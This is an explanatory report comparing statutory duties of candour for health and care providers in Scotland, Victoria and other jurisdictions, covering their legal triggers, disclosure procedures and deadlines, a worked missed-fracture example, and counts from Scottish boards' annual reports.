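# Statutory candour duties in Scotland, Victoria and other jurisdictions: how they are designed, whether they increase disclosure, and what AI agent reporting can take from them

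## What a statutory duty of candour is and where it is law

A statutory duty of candour is a legal duty on a health or care organisation. When an incident in its care has caused serious harm, the organisation must tell the patient or the family, apologise, and explain what happened. England introduced one in 2014. Scotland, the Australian state of Victoria, Wales and Ireland followed over the next ten years, and Northern Ireland is preparing a Bill.

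A recent English case illustrates what the duty is for. An 18-year-old woman from Liverpool went to a hospital emergency department with a rash. She was prescribed adrenaline into the muscle, but staff put it into a vein. Her heart raced, her lungs bled and filled with fluid, and she ended up on a ventilator in intensive care. The hospital group then denied that anyone had given her the adrenaline and did not explain why someone had crossed it out on her chart. She spent years asking what had happened and is now 23. The Public Service Ombudsman, who handles complaints about the NHS, closed the case in May 2026 after finding that the hospitals had not considered their obligations under the duty of candour regulations (*Ombudsman launches investigation into duty of candour*, 2026).

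The hospital had to tell her about the incident as soon as reasonably practicable, give her a truthful account, offer support, apologise, and then confirm all this in writing.

A generation earlier the law gave patients no such claim. *Duties of Candour in Healthcare* (Quick, 2022) recounts the case of Robbie Powell, who died in 1990, aged ten, of Addison's disease, a disorder of the adrenal glands. A paediatrician had suspected the disease and had written to the boy's GP about testing, but no test followed and nobody told the parents of the suspicion. The health authority later admitted negligence and paid £80,000, but it did not have to explain what had gone wrong. When the family took their case to the European Court of Human Rights, the court observed that doctors had no duty to give the parents of a child who died through their negligence "a truthful account of the circumstances of the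 death". A senior judge, Sir John Donaldson, had remarked in an earlier negligence case that doctors do owe their patients candour, but the courts never developed the remark into a free-standing duty.

### How it differs from professional codes and open disclosure policy

Robbie Powell's father campaigned for a law, but the first change was to a professional code. In 1998 the General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates British doctors, told them to give patients who had suffered serious harm a full explanation and, when appropriate, an apology. The GMC and the nursing regulator issued more demanding joint guidance in 2015. This professional duty of candour applies to each clinician personally and covers even low harm, but lets them judge whether to tell patients about near misses. On enforcement, Quick notes that candour about harm to patients does not feature directly in the decisions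 of fitness-to-practise panels, whose honesty cases have concerned matters such as undisclosed convictions and money.

Open disclosure is a looser idea. The term is the usual Australian one for telling a patient openly about an adverse event, whether or not a law requires it. Australia has had a national open disclosure standard since 2003 and a revised framework since 2012, and hospitals follow them as policy. Harrison, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *A Mixed Methods Evaluation of the Statutory Duty of Candour*, write that frameworks of this kind brought limited progress in how often or how well hospitals disclosed. Among the main barriers they list fear of the legal consequences of an apology and the absence of any mandatory requirement. (They are summarising earlier research in a study protocol, so this is a reason for trying a law and no measure of what a law achieves.)

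Under a statutory duty, the organisation itself must disclose, and the state can hold it to account if it doesn't. In England, the Care Quality Commission (CQC), the national care regulator, can prosecute. The first case to reach court ended in a £1,600 fine for a Plymouth hospital trust that had not disclosed details of a surgical procedure or apologised after a 91-year-old patient died.

These laws require only a modest apology. Scotland's *Health (Tobacco, Nicotine etc. and Care) (Scotland) Act 2016* defines it as "a statement of sorrow or regret" and adds that it is not in itself an admission of negligence. English law uses similar words, and Quick calls the result a partial apology at best, because nobody has to acknowledge having caused the harm. He also doubts that every incident needs more than this, since the duty covers known complications that no one could have prevented.

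### Where the duty is law

| Jurisdiction | Law | In force | Who owes the duty | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England | Regulation 20, Health and Social Care Act 2008 (Regulated Activities) Regulations 2014 | November 2014 for NHS bodies; April 2015 for other providers | Health and social care providers registered with the CQC | The patient or a representative |
| Scotland | Health (Tobacco, Nicotine etc. and Care) (Scotland) Act 2016 | 1 April 2018 | The "responsible person": the organisation providing a health, care or social work service | The person who received the service, or someone acting for them if they have died or lack capacity |
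| Victoria | Health Legislation Amendment (Quality and Safety) Act 2022 | 30 November 2022 | Health service entities | The patient, or their family or carer |
| Wales | Health and Social Care (Quality and Engagement) (Wales) Act 2020 | 1 April 2023 | Providers of NHS services, including primary care | The patient or service user |
| Ireland | Patient Safety (Notifiable Incidents and Open Disclosure) Act 2023 | 26 September 2024, except section 68 | Public and private health services providers | The patient, the family or both |

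The Scottish duty is broad. Scottish Care's *Duty of Candour* says it covers almost ten thousand organisations, including pharmacies, opticians, care homes, and fostering and adoption services. The Welsh duty has a low threshold. The GMC's *Openness and honesty when things go wrong* says it applies to unexpected or unintended harm that is "more than minimal".

Ireland's Act instead lists specific serious incidents. According to gov.ie's *Minister for Health announces commencement of the Patient Safety*, providers must notify an outside body of the same incidents that they disclose to patients. The Act became law in May 2023, and the minister brought it into operation in 2024 through the Irish Statute Book's *Patient Safety (Notifiable Incidents and Open Disclosure) Act 2023 (Commencement) Order 2024* (2024). Section 68 still had no commencement date in May 2025.

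England has had its duty longest, and compliance there remains in dispute. The government began a review of the duty in late 2023 and stopped taking evidence in May 2024. In 2026 the Public Service Ombudsman was still pressing the government to publish the findings, and opened a separate investigation into why NHS trusts keep failing to meet the duty. Mondaq's *Duty Of Candour*, a solicitor's comment on the Thirlwall Inquiry into events at the Countess of Chester Hospital, reports that Lady Justice Thirlwall concluded the trust had repeatedly failed to be candid with parents, investigators and regulators.

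Northern Ireland is the only part of the United Kingdom without an organisational duty. A public inquiry into the deaths of five children in hospital recommended one in January 2018, and the Department of Health consulted on three versions in 2021. All three backed the organisational duty with criminal sanctions but differed in how they treated individual staff. In September 2025, in *Department of Health Proposals on a Duty of Candour Bill*, the health minister, Nesbitt (2025), told the Assembly that he had asked officials to develop a Bill on the organisational duty, aiming for the current Assembly term. Five months later, in *Update on Departmental Policies in Relation to Quality and Safety*, Nesbitt (2026) reported that they were still working on it. Meanwhile, Northern Ireland has a Being Open Framework, a non-statutory policy that health and care bodies began to implement on 1 April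 2026.

For individuals, Nesbitt is relying on the UK-wide Public Office (Accountability) Bill, or "Hillsborough Law". Major's *Hillsborough Law update* dates its second reading in the House of Lords to 1 September 2026. The word "candour" is a little misleading here, because the Bill's main duty requires public bodies and officials to be frank with inquiries and investigations, according to Mondaq's *The Hillsborough Law Bill*. A patient injured by a hospital would still need the separate organisational duty to get an explanation directly.

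### Why Scotland and Victoria legislated

The Scottish law grew out of failures of care at the Mid Staffordshire hospital trust in England. The Scottish Government's *Equalities Impact Assessment (EQIA) for the Health (Tobacco, Nicotine etc and Care)* Bill cites the public inquiry into those failures, whose chair, Robert Francis, recommended that patients be told about serious harm whether or not they ask. Campaigners had wanted a Scottish duty for some time. AvMA, a charity for people harmed by medical accidents, recalls officials telling it that a law was unnecessary or could not work, and says that interest grew after Mid Staffordshire. By October 2014, a month before England's duty took effect, ministers were consulting on a Scottish one. In the Scottish Government's *New candour proposals for care* (2014), the health secretary, Alex Neil, called Scottish care some of the safest in the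 world. The stated reason for a law was that the government only encouraged services to report significant adverse events, whereas a statute would require openness "on every occasion". The law was also meant to remove an inconsistency, since doctors already had a professional duty of candour and some other care workers had none. The Scottish Parliament passed the Bill in March 2016.

Victoria's law began with a cluster of avoidable deaths of babies around the time of birth at Djerriwarrh Health Services, where open disclosure did not take place. In 2015 the state's health minister commissioned a review, led by Stephen Duckett, and its 2016 report, *Targeting Zero*, made 179 recommendations. The review found catastrophic failures of clinical governance at Djerriwarrh and warned that the conditions behind them existed elsewhere too. In recommendation 5.3, it called for a statutory duty on all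 hospitals to inform "any person harmed while receiving care" and to apologise. The minister referred the proposal to an Expert Working Group in 2017, and the group's advice was published in August 2020 as the Victorian Government's *A statutory duty of candour*. The group approved of Australia's existing framework but argued for a law because disclosure still did not always happen and clinicians feared lawsuits. It said a statute could make clear when disclosure must occur and who is accountable for it, and it wanted boards to be accountable.

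The group also changed the proposal in ways that affect any later count of disclosures. It limited the duty to harm in the state's two most serious severity ratings, changing "any person harmed" to any person significantly harmed, and left less serious harm to the ordinary open disclosure policy. It recommended that health services routinely report to the department. It rejected fines because it thought punishing failures to disclose might lead to more secrecy, and preferred to use existing powers against services that persistently break the duty. It wanted the law to protect apologies and internal incident reviews, but to let the written factual explanation given to the patient be used in court.

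In both Scotland and Victoria, people doubted that a law could produce candour. The Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors, surveyed its Scottish members (296 replied) and argued that only a change of culture would replace fear with an eagerness to report and explain. The Victorian group partly agreed, warning that a statute without other support "will inevitably fail". Quick disagrees, arguing that a statute gets attention that guidance never got and can change what staff regard as normal. That seems to me a plausible account of how boards behave, but he describes his evidence for it as anecdotal.

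### From an event to a published figure

Every statistic about these duties depends on a series of steps. First, a member of staff, the patient or a relative recognises that an event may have harmed the patient. The organisation then classifies the event by deciding whether it meets the legal trigger. If it does, the organisation tells the patient, carries out a review, records some figures and perhaps publishes them. A case can drop out at any step, and later figures will not include it.

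The Liverpool hospitals failed to disclose what had happened, but in another of the Public Service Ombudsman's cases the trust misclassified the harm. A man with a brain tumour and diabetes insipidus, which makes the body lose too much water, went 48 hours in hospital without his essential daily medication and lost more than three litres of fluid. The trust, Sherwood Forest Hospitals, rated this as low harm, so it did not report the incident to the CQC. The ombudsman judged the harm moderate, and the trust agreed after a fresh review, but by then the man had died without learning the facts.

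Even well-meaning organisations find it hard to decide which incidents trigger the duty. Seven years after the Scottish duty took effect, the Scottish Government's *Organisational Duty of Candour* (2025) gave providers new examples of when to activate the procedure and a fuller definition of incidents that "could result in" harm, which suggests that many had been unsure when the duty applied.

This report uses three terms to distinguish these failures. An eligible event is one that meets the legal trigger, whether or not anyone classified it as eligible. The recognition rate is the share of eligible events that the organisation classifies as eligible. The disclosure rate is the share of all eligible events that the organisation discloses to the affected person. Published figures usually divide disclosures by the events the organisation recognised, rather than by all eligible events.

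Suppose a hospital has 100 eligible events in a year, recognises 40 of them and tells 38 of those patients. It can publish a figure of 95%, the share of recognised events it disclosed. Its recognition rate is 40%, and its disclosure rate across all eligible events is 38%, or somewhat higher if clinicians told a few of the other 60 patients on their own initiative. The next year, again with 100 eligible events, it recognises 60 and tells 54 of those patients. The hospital would appear less candid because its published figure fell to 90%, even though it told 16 more patients.

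An organisation may not disclose an event even when it has certainly noticed it. English trusts had to report severe birth injuries within 30 days to NHS Resolution, the body that handles claims against them. Quick cites a review of the scheme's first year, which found that only 77% of trusts had told the families about such incidents, although they had reported them to NHS Resolution. This gap could be seen because NHS Resolution held a list of the cases. No such list exists for events that nobody recognised, so an estimate of those has to come from outside the reporting system, for instance from independent reviewers reading patient records or from surveys of patients.

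## How an incident becomes a disclosure

In Scotland and Victoria, the duty begins when a health professional judges that an incident was serious enough to count, and the time limits run from that judgement. Scottish law doesn't specify how many days the professional has to make it. In Victoria, at least one large hospital network has set its own limit.

### The Scottish procedure

Under the *Health (Tobacco, Nicotine etc. and Care) (Scotland) Act 2016*, a provider must follow the duty of candour procedure after an unintended or unexpected incident if a registered health professional thinks that it led, or could lead, to an outcome on a statutory list. The professional must also think that the outcome results directly from the incident rather than from the natural course of the patient's illness. The listed outcomes range from death and permanent loss of function to pain or psychological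 harm that lasts at least 28 days. They also include any increase in the person's treatment, with no minimum, which makes the threshold fairly low. In one example from the Scottish Government's March 2025 guidance, a biopsy specimen goes missing after an endoscopy, and the incident qualifies because the patient needs a second endoscopy.

The professional must have had no part in the incident, but can be a colleague of those involved. The Medical Defence Union's *Duty of candour* (2024) tells its doctor members that staying impartial is harder when the people involved may be friends. If a small home-care service employs no health professional, the Scottish Government suggests asking someone who already knows the patient's history, such as the GP.

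The words "could result in" cause the most trouble, because even the fuller 2025 definition is inconsistent. One passage says the duty applies if the incident "theoretically could have resulted in harm", but the next says it doesn't apply if the incident did no harm and was unlikely to. If a nurse gives a patient the wrong tablet, which carries a small risk of a severe reaction, and the patient is fine, the case fits both passages. The Medical Defence Union takes the test to be whether harm is probable, which would exclude this case. Psychological harm is simpler, because the patient's own account is supposed to count for most and no psychiatric diagnosis is needed.

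*The Duty of Candour Procedure (Scotland) Regulations 2018* (2018) set out the procedure, which starts on the day the provider receives the professional's opinion (the "procedure start date"). The provider must first notify the patient or their representative, give an account of the incident as far as it knows the facts, and say what it will do next. If the start date is more than a month after the incident, the provider must also explain why. It must withhold anything that would prejudice a criminal investigation.

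The Regulations set no deadline for this first contact. Scottish Government guidance describes contact within ten working days of the start date as good practice. This has no legal force, although providers sometimes treat good practice as law. The guidance also says that staff "must" contact the patient and say that a review is under way if there is any indication that such an incident may have happened. The patient would then hear about the review before the professional had given an opinion. The Regulations do not require this earlier contact, so a provider that omits it has not broken them.

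The provider must then offer the patient a written apology, in addition to anything staff said at the time, and supply it if the patient wants it. The Scottish Government asks for a personal letter that takes account of what the incident meant to that patient. The provider must also invite the patient to a meeting and take questions beforehand. At the meeting, it gives its account, explains how it will investigate, hears the patient's views and mentions any other legal or review process under way. Afterwards, it gives the patient a note of the meeting and the name of someone to contact. The Regulations set no deadline for these steps.

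The provider must also review the circumstances. It can choose the form of the review, and the Scottish Government expects most providers to use a process they already have, such as a significant adverse event review or a hospital team's regular meeting about deaths and complications. Reviewers must ask for the patient's views and take account of them. If the review isn't finished within three months of the start date, the provider must explain the delay to the patient but has no further deadline. The Medical Defence Union mentions an expectation that the whole process will be finished within four months of the incident, but this isn't in the Regulations.

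The written report must describe how the reviewers worked, what the provider will do to improve its service, and when it took each step of the procedure. The list of required contents does not include what went wrong, so a provider could comply with the letter of the Regulations and leave the cause out of the report. The patient should have heard an account of the incident by then, in the notification and at the meeting. The provider only has to offer the report, so a patient who never replies to the offer won't receive it.

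The Regulations also require the provider to train everyone who carries out the procedure and to give employees involved in an incident details of available support. The Medical Defence Union describes this as unique to the Scottish duty. The Scottish Government recommends that providers go further and offer immediate access to support and a chance to talk about the incident, partly because this can reduce sickness absence.

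### The Victorian procedure

In Victoria, the duty applies after a serious adverse patient safety event (SAPSE). This is an event in a patient's care that, in the reasonable opinion of a registered health practitioner, has caused or is likely to cause unintended or unexpected harm. The harm must be moderate or severe, or be psychological harm that lasts at least 28 days. Moderate harm means a moderate increase in treatment, such as an unplanned return to surgery, so the lost biopsy that clearly triggers the Scottish duty would less clearly trigger Victoria's.

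Safer Care Victoria's *Victorian Duty of Candour Framework* (2022), a guide from the state's agency for health care quality, illustrates the definition of a SAPSE with a patient called Terry. He accepts the risk of bleeding before cancer surgery on his neck, then bleeds and needs a second operation. If the nurses were monitoring him properly and caught the bleeding early, this is not a SAPSE, because bleeding is a known risk and the staff handled it well. If they missed his checks during an emergency elsewhere on the ward and discovered the bleeding when he struggled to breathe, it is a SAPSE. He has the second operation in both cases, so the classification depends on whether his care went as intended, which the staff who provided it know best.

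Unlike Scotland's law, Victoria's definition of a serious adverse patient safety event (SAPSE) doesn't exclude practitioners involved in the incident from giving the opinion that triggers the duty. Each service designs its own process for confirming a SAPSE. *SAPSE Confirmation and SAPSE Review* (Lamb, 2023) describes a "SAPSE huddle" at Western Health, a hospital network in Melbourne, where staff confirm the event, choose the type of investigation and decide who should meet the patient. The candour process begins only after these steps. At Monash Health, another Melbourne network, the quality unit reviews the facts and confirms the event with a senior manager, according to the network's *Statutory Duty of Candour*. If practitioners disagree, a service's policy can give the decision to a committee or, in a small service, to the chief executive, who may not be a clinician.

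Once the service has confirmed a SAPSE, it works to fixed limits under the Victorian Duty of Candour Guidelines, which are legally binding. Monash Health's *Statutory Duty of Candour Implementation November 2022* (2022) puts them on one page:

- an apology and whatever facts staff know, within 24 hours
- first steps to arrange a meeting, within 3 business days
- the meeting itself, within 10 business days
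- a written summary of the meeting, within 10 business days after it
- the review and its report, within 50 business days.

A law firm's summary, Lander & Rogers' *Open disclosure to patients under Victoria duty of candour laws*, gives the same time limits for the meeting, the summary and the review. Safer Care Victoria (2023) puts the whole process at 50 to 75 working days, so the limit for the review is evidently longer in some cases. For a sentinel event, one of the most serious kinds of SAPSE, the service also sends its review findings to the agency, and Safer Care Victoria (2023) set the deadline for sending them at 50 days to match.

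The report must contain a written account of the facts, an apology, a description of how the service responded, and the steps it has taken to prevent a repeat. This requirement is firmer than Scotland's because a Victorian service can't leave out what happened.

#### Opting out

A Victorian patient can opt out of the process only by signing a statement. Safer Care Victoria's *Statutory Duty of Candour (SDC)*, a question-and-answer sheet for hospitals, says that a hospital breaches the Act if it stops the process because the patient refused verbally or because a clinician signed on the patient's behalf. If a patient wants to opt out but doesn't sign, the process continues and staff have to keep trying to engage them. A patient who has signed can withdraw the statement later.

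Victoria's signed opt-out is cumbersome for everyone, and the agency partly apologises for it, but the signature makes it hard for a hospital to record a refusal that the patient never gave. Scotland requires no signature. If a patient "declines to communicate", the provider records its attempts at contact and no longer has to tell the patient anything. The Scottish provider must still carry out its review, whereas in Victoria the agency only recommends one after a signed opt-out, except for sentinel events.

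#### Legal protection

Victorian law bars the use of a SAPSE review in legal or regulatory proceedings, according to *Legal duty of candour to be introduced in Victoria*, which Avant wrote for the doctors it insures. The idea is that staff will speak more openly to reviewers if their words can't be used against them. But families who later sue may have to prove from other evidence what the reviewers have already established.

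Victoria and Scotland also protect apologies differently. In Victoria, an apology can't be used as evidence of fault in civil or disciplinary proceedings, even if it admits fault. This would protect a surgeon who says "I'm sorry, we missed it." The Scottish Government says in its answers to common questions that if a statement contains both an apology and an admission of fault, only the apology is inadmissible. A cautious Scottish hospital therefore has a reason to keep its apology vague, or at least separate from the explanation.

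### The procedures side by side

The other three duties follow the same broad pattern but have different thresholds. In England, according to the Patient Safety Management Network (2025), the first notice has to be in person.

| | Scotland | Victoria | England, Wales and Ireland, in outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Incident that led or could lead to death or listed harm, including any increase in treatment | Actual or likely harm that is moderate, severe, or psychological for 28 days or more | England: moderate harm or worse. Wales: more than minimal harm. Ireland: a statutory list of incidents |
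| Who decides | A registered health professional with no part in the incident | A registered health practitioner; local policy settles disputes | England: a health care professional |
| Clock starts | When the provider receives the opinion | When the service confirms the SAPSE | |
| First contact | As soon as reasonably practicable; 10 working days is good practice | 24 hours | England: in person, as soon as reasonably practicable |
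| Apology | Written apology offered; given if wanted | Within 24 hours, and again in the report | England: in person, then in writing |
| Meeting | No fixed date | 10 business days; summary 10 business days later | |
| Review | Explanation due if it takes over 3 months | Usually 50 business days | |
| Patient refuses | Provider records it | Signed statement | |
| Protection | Apology is not an admission | Apology and review both kept out of court as evidence of fault | England: apology is not an admission |

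### A missed fracture, found three weeks after discharge

Suppose a man falls off his bicycle and spends a night in hospital. A doctor reads the X-ray of his wrist as normal, and the hospital discharges him on Monday 15 June 2026. On Monday 6 July a radiologist checking old images sees a fracture of the scaphoid, a small bone near the base of the thumb. The hospital calls him back the same day for another X-ray. He has been using the hand and the pieces have moved, so he needs an operation where a cast would probably have been enough. On Monday 13 July a surgeon who was not involved in his care gives the opinion that the missed fracture led to the operation.

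By then he already knows that his wrist is broken, because staff had to tell him in order to treat it. He may not know that the fracture was visible on the first X-ray in June, and a hospital could treat the wrist without telling him.

The next table shows how both procedures would apply to him. The last column marks each point where someone's judgement can end the process before he hears about the mistake.

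| Date in 2026 | In Scotland | In Victoria | Judgement that can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 July | Radiologist finds the fracture; the guidance says to tell him that a review is under way | Radiologist finds the fracture | Whether to log a mistake or just correct the X-ray report |
| 7 to 12 July | Hospital looks for someone to give an opinion | Staff rate how severe the incident was | Whether it is serious enough to pass on |
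| 13 July | Opinion arrives; procedure starts | Hospital confirms a SAPSE | Whether the harm meets the trigger, and whether the mistake caused it |
| 14 July | | Last day for the apology and known facts | In Scotland, whether staff have tried hard enough to reach him |
| 16 July | | Last day to start arranging the meeting | |
| 27 July | Good-practice date for first contact | Last day for the meeting | |
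| 10 August | | Last day for the summary of a meeting held on 27 July | |
| 21 September | | Last day for the review report | |
| 12 October | Three months end; hospital must explain if the review is unfinished | | |

A Victorian hospital must finish the meeting by the day on which a Scottish hospital should ideally have made first contact. The review deadlines are closer together, at about ten weeks in Victoria and thirteen in Scotland. If the surgeon's opinion had reached the Scottish hospital a week later, on 20 July, more than a month would have passed since the incident, and the hospital would have had to explain the delay to the man.

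The decision on 13 July could easily go the other way. Broken scaphoids sometimes shift even in a cast, and a surgeon might honestly conclude that the man would have needed the operation anyway. In Scotland, the harm would then count as a result of the injury rather than the missed X-ray, so the statutory procedure would never start. A Victorian hospital could likewise call the operation a known risk of this kind of fracture. In England, the Department of Health and Social Care's *Findings of the call for evidence on the statutory duty of candour* (2024) also reports concern that the duty is triggered inconsistently.

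What the hospital does with a "no" also differs. Safer Care Victoria tells services to record a decision that an event was not a SAPSE, and a patient who disagrees can complain to the state's Health Complaints Commissioner, who will examine the classification. The Scottish Regulations require a record only when the provider follows the procedure. An auditor in Victoria could therefore pull the rejected cases and check them, while in Scotland there may be no such file to pull. (The complaint route helps only patients who already suspect something. The man with the broken wrist would first have to wonder about his June X-ray.)

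When the statutory process ends, Scottish doctors still have their professional duty of candour, and Victorian hospitals should still follow the ordinary open disclosure policy. Someone may well tell the man, but the statutory timetable won't apply.

### Fixed deadlines or flexible ones

The main argument for fixed deadlines is accountability. It is hard to prove that a hospital failed to act "as soon as reasonably practicable", because a busy hospital can always point to something else it had to do, but it is easy to check whether it called the family by a set date. A deadline also helps patients know when to complain, for example if a leaflet promises a meeting within ten business days and no one has called by then. Finally, it protects disclosure from being delayed by other work, including other investigations. The Scottish Government tells providers not to let another review delay the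 procedure, which suggests that some do.

The penalty for missing a Victorian deadline is mild. Safer Care Victoria classes altered timelines as minor non-compliance and may respond by helping the service improve. The minister can name services publicly only after two or more serious failures. Still, a missed deadline is a breach that the agency can count, whereas a Scottish review can take six months without breaking any rule if the provider explains the delay.

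A weakness of fixed deadlines is that they run from a decision the hospital itself makes. Safer Care Victoria has described this starting point in several ways. In a February 2023 leaflet for patients, it promised an apology within 24 hours of the service "recognising" the harm (Safer Care Victoria, 2023), but in the December version it counted from when the service confirms that the harm has happened (Safer Care Victoria, 2023). The difference could be a week or more, as it was for the man with the broken wrist. A hospital that isn't ready to talk can delay the start of the 24 hours by holding another meeting about whether the event was a SAPSE.

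The case for flexibility is strongest after a death. Within a day, a hospital may know only that a patient died unexpectedly, but under a 24-hour rule it has to ring a family in shock and apologise for something it can't yet explain. If the first account turns out to be wrong, the correction will sound like a change of story. The Scottish Government asks providers to consider whether someone needs time to take in what has happened before a full conversation, and a 24-hour rule leaves little room for that. A fixed deadline is also awkward when an incident affects many patients. The Scottish guidance recommends notifying them all at the same time to limit rumour, so the first patients identified have to wait until the last have been identified.

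Victoria's design answers part of this objection. The first call needs only an apology and whatever staff know, and the full meeting can wait up to ten business days. After an apology, "We don't know yet why he died, and we'll ring again on Thursday" would satisfy the rule, and most families would probably rather hear that than nothing. The limit on the meeting is harder to defend. A family may have a funeral to arrange in those two weeks, and if they say they aren't ready but won't sign an opt-out, the hospital has to keep approaching them. A better rule would require the hospital to offer a date within ten business days and let the family choose a later one.

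The decision on whether the duty applies needs a deadline more than any other step. It doesn't have to wait until a grieving relative is ready, and until it is made the patient has no firm legal claim to be told anything under the procedure. Monash Health requires staff to confirm harm within one business day of an incident entering the system. Under that rule, if the radiologist had logged the missed fracture on 6 July, the hospital would have had to decide by 7 July and apologise by 8 July.

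## Scotland's published annual reports and what they show

Every organisation covered by the Scottish duty must publish a report on it each year, so anyone can look up how many incidents a health board recognised and how well the board thinks it handled them.

### What section 24 requires

Under section 24 of the *Health (Tobacco, Nicotine etc. and Care) (Scotland) Act 2016*, an organisation must prepare its report "as soon as reasonably practicable" after the financial year ends, with no fixed deadline. An organisation that had no incidents must still report.

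The report must give the number and nature of the incidents to which the duty applied, and the provider's assessment of how far it carried out the duty. It must also describe the provider's policies and procedures, including how staff identify and report incidents and what support staff and patients can get. If an incident led the provider to change those policies, the report must describe the change. The provider may add other information, but it doesn't have to state how many incidents it considered and rejected. A board that wrote "we had 30 incidents of these types and followed the procedure" would probably satisfy the first two requirements.

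The report must not name anyone or include information that the provider considers likely to identify someone. Some boards therefore print small numbers as "<5", which doesn't always hide them. NHS Highland's *Duty of Candour Annual Report 2024-2025* masks the counts for three types of harm this way and prints true zeros as 0. The other rows add up to 39 out of a total of 42, so each of the three hidden counts must be one.

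Providers can publish the report however they think appropriate. Boards usually put it on their websites, but one GP practice's *Duty of Candour Policy* (2025) offers anonymised details of its annual report only on request, which does not seem to count as publishing. NHS Greater Glasgow and Clyde, Scotland's largest board, put its *Duty of Candour Annual Report 2023-2024* (2025) online in January 2025, nine months after the year ended. It covered the duty for the following year in one section of a much longer document, its *Clinical Governance Annual Report 2024-2025* (2025), which it posted in December 2025.

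When a provider publishes its annual report, it must notify one of three bodies. Independent health care services notify Healthcare Improvement Scotland, care and social work services notify the Care Inspectorate, and all other health services notify the Scottish Ministers. Each body can serve a notice requiring a provider to supply information about the matters in its annual report by a set date, and each may publish a report on compliance. Section 24 contains no penalty for a provider that doesn't publish an annual report.

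It is unclear whether anyone has ever served such a notice. The Scottish Government's March 2025 guidance describes a milder routine. The two inspectorates ask services in their annual returns whether they have published a report, and the government may ask a provider why its report lacks required content. The closest thing to a compliance report is the government's review of the first year.

### The first-year review

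*The Organisational Duty of Candour Procedure* (Jamieson, 2020) compared the 2018/19 reports with section 24, item by item. Jamieson, a PhD intern at the Scottish Government, also interviewed the people responsible for the duty at several health boards.

Her counts are inconsistent. She gives a total of 19 reports, but her breakdown adds up to 16, with 14 from territorial boards, which run the health service in a region, and 2 from special boards, which provide national services such as ambulances. Elsewhere she refers to 23 reports. She also mentions visits to eight boards but lists only seven.

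Her appendix clears up most of this. It lists 23 organisations individually: 14 territorial boards, 5 special boards and a sample of 4 primary care providers that had incidents to report. One of the boards, Greater Glasgow and Clyde, had not published by November 2019, so the better figure is 22 published reports, 18 of them from boards.

In the first year, five territorial boards, three special boards and one dental practice left out content that section 24 requires. The appendix marks six of the 18 board reports as lacking information on the number and nature of incidents, the first item on the statutory list. Others did not describe the support they offered, or mentioned only an online training course. Six of the 22 had not notified ministers.

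Most primary care providers (GPs, dentists, pharmacists and opticians) had published nothing. Some boards told Jamieson that they didn't know who was supposed to remind these providers, and some had no list of them. NHS Highland had emailed a template to its GP practices, and Jamieson understood that this had worked well. She did not examine care homes or social work services.

Wales also requires annual reports, but under its 2020 Act primary care practices send theirs to the local health board, which publishes a summary, so at least one body is responsible for collecting them. Welsh and Scottish counts would not measure the same thing, because the two duties have different thresholds.

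The boards that Jamieson interviewed found the guidance late, confusing or too general, and several thought boards were inconsistent in deciding which incidents triggered the duty. One board worried about the effect on families. It had applied the procedure to a death after the relatives had begun to grieve, and felt that this had renewed their distress.

Boards were also nervous about how the media might use the reports, with some reason. The Press and Journal's *Deaths among 88 blunders probed by north and north east health chiefs* calls the incidents "blunders", although the duty doesn't depend on anyone being at fault. An NHS Grampian spokesman told the newspaper that the board's total had since dropped to 60 because a review found five cases did not trigger the duty. Boards that apply the duty more broadly will report more cases and can expect worse headlines.

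### What the 2025 guidance changed

Jamieson had suggested a standard template for the annual reports. An optional form already existed, but boards found its categories of harm hard to apply. The Scottish Government provided new templates with its March 2025 guidance. The guidance is non-statutory, so providers can still choose their own format.

The government now also asks providers to state how many people each incident affected. Without that figure, a screening error that harms 200 patients counts as one incident in the total, the same as one patient's fall.

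Providers can publish an addendum after finishing cases that were open when the report came out. NHS Lanarkshire was already doing this, with addenda in August 2023 and September 2024. The guidance also confirms that a report must cover every GP and dental practice, but a board may produce a single shared report for all its GPs.

Boards notify their most serious adverse events, known as Category 1, to a national body. The most promising change is that they may now choose to explain in the annual report why the duty did not apply to some of these events. If a board notified 20 Category 1 events, applied the duty to nine and explained the difference, readers would learn whether it had attributed the harm in the other 11 to the patients' illnesses. Outsiders could then compare serious events with disclosures, at least for the worst cases. None of the four board reports for 2024/25 in the next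 table gives such reasons, though all four boards published after the guidance came out.

### Incidents and rates

The number of incidents varies widely between boards. NHS Ayrshire & Arran's *Duty of Candour Annual Report 2024-2025* (2026) lists the most, with 124, while NHS Forth Valley's *Duty of Candour Annual Report* (2025) lists seven.

NHS Lothian, which covers Edinburgh, has reported steadier numbers. It counted 37 incidents in its *Duty of Candour Annual Report 2021-22*, 41 in each of its *Duty of Candour Annual Report 2022-23* and *Duty of Candour Annual Report 2023-24* (2024), and 33 in its *Duty of Candour Annual Report* for 2024/25. The Fife counts come from NHS Fife's *Organisational Duty of Candour Annual Report 2021-2022* and *Duty of Candour Annual Report 2022-2023*, and the population from its *Duty of Candour Annual Report 2023-2024*.

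The rates below divide the last count in each row by the population that the board itself gives.

| Board | Incidents by reporting year | Population | Rate per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHS Ayrshire & Arran | 187 in 2022/23; 124 in 2024/25 | 376,000 | 33.0 |
| NHS Highland | 22, 53, 36, 29, 30 and 42, from 2019/20 to 2024/25 | 323,620 | 13.0 |
| NHS Fife | 36 in 2021/22; 33 in 2022/23 | 368,000 | 9.0 |
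| NHS Lothian | 37, 41, 41 and 33, from 2021/22 to 2024/25 | 916,310 | 3.6 |
| NHS Forth Valley | 7 in 2024/25 | 306,000 | 2.3 |

The population for Lothian is from 2022/23. The board's latest report has "more than 850,000", which would raise the rate only to 3.9.

Some special boards have no local population, so a rate per head can't be calculated for them. Lawrence's *Duty of Candour Annual Report 2020/21* (2021) records 11 incidents at NHS 24, the national telephone advice service, in 2019/20 and seven in 2020/21. NHS 24's *Duty of Candour Annual Report 2021/22* (2023) records seven again in 2021/22.

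Section 24 doesn't require anyone to add up the reports. The closest thing to a national total comes from a local newspaper, the Troon Times, which reported at least 442 incidents in health boards' reports for 2022/23, including 80 in which a patient died. Ayrshire & Arran accounted for 187 of these (42%), although only about 7% of Scotland's people live there. The 187 in the table also comes from the Troon Times. The total leaves out care homes and other providers that are not health boards, and one board's way of counting has a large effect on it.

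#### Which year an incident belongs to

Boards differ in which cases they count in a given year. NHS Highland counts the cases it confirmed during the year, including some that happened earlier, and holds undecided cases over to the next report. The rise in its count from 30 to 42 could therefore mean that more incidents happened or that staff worked through a backlog.

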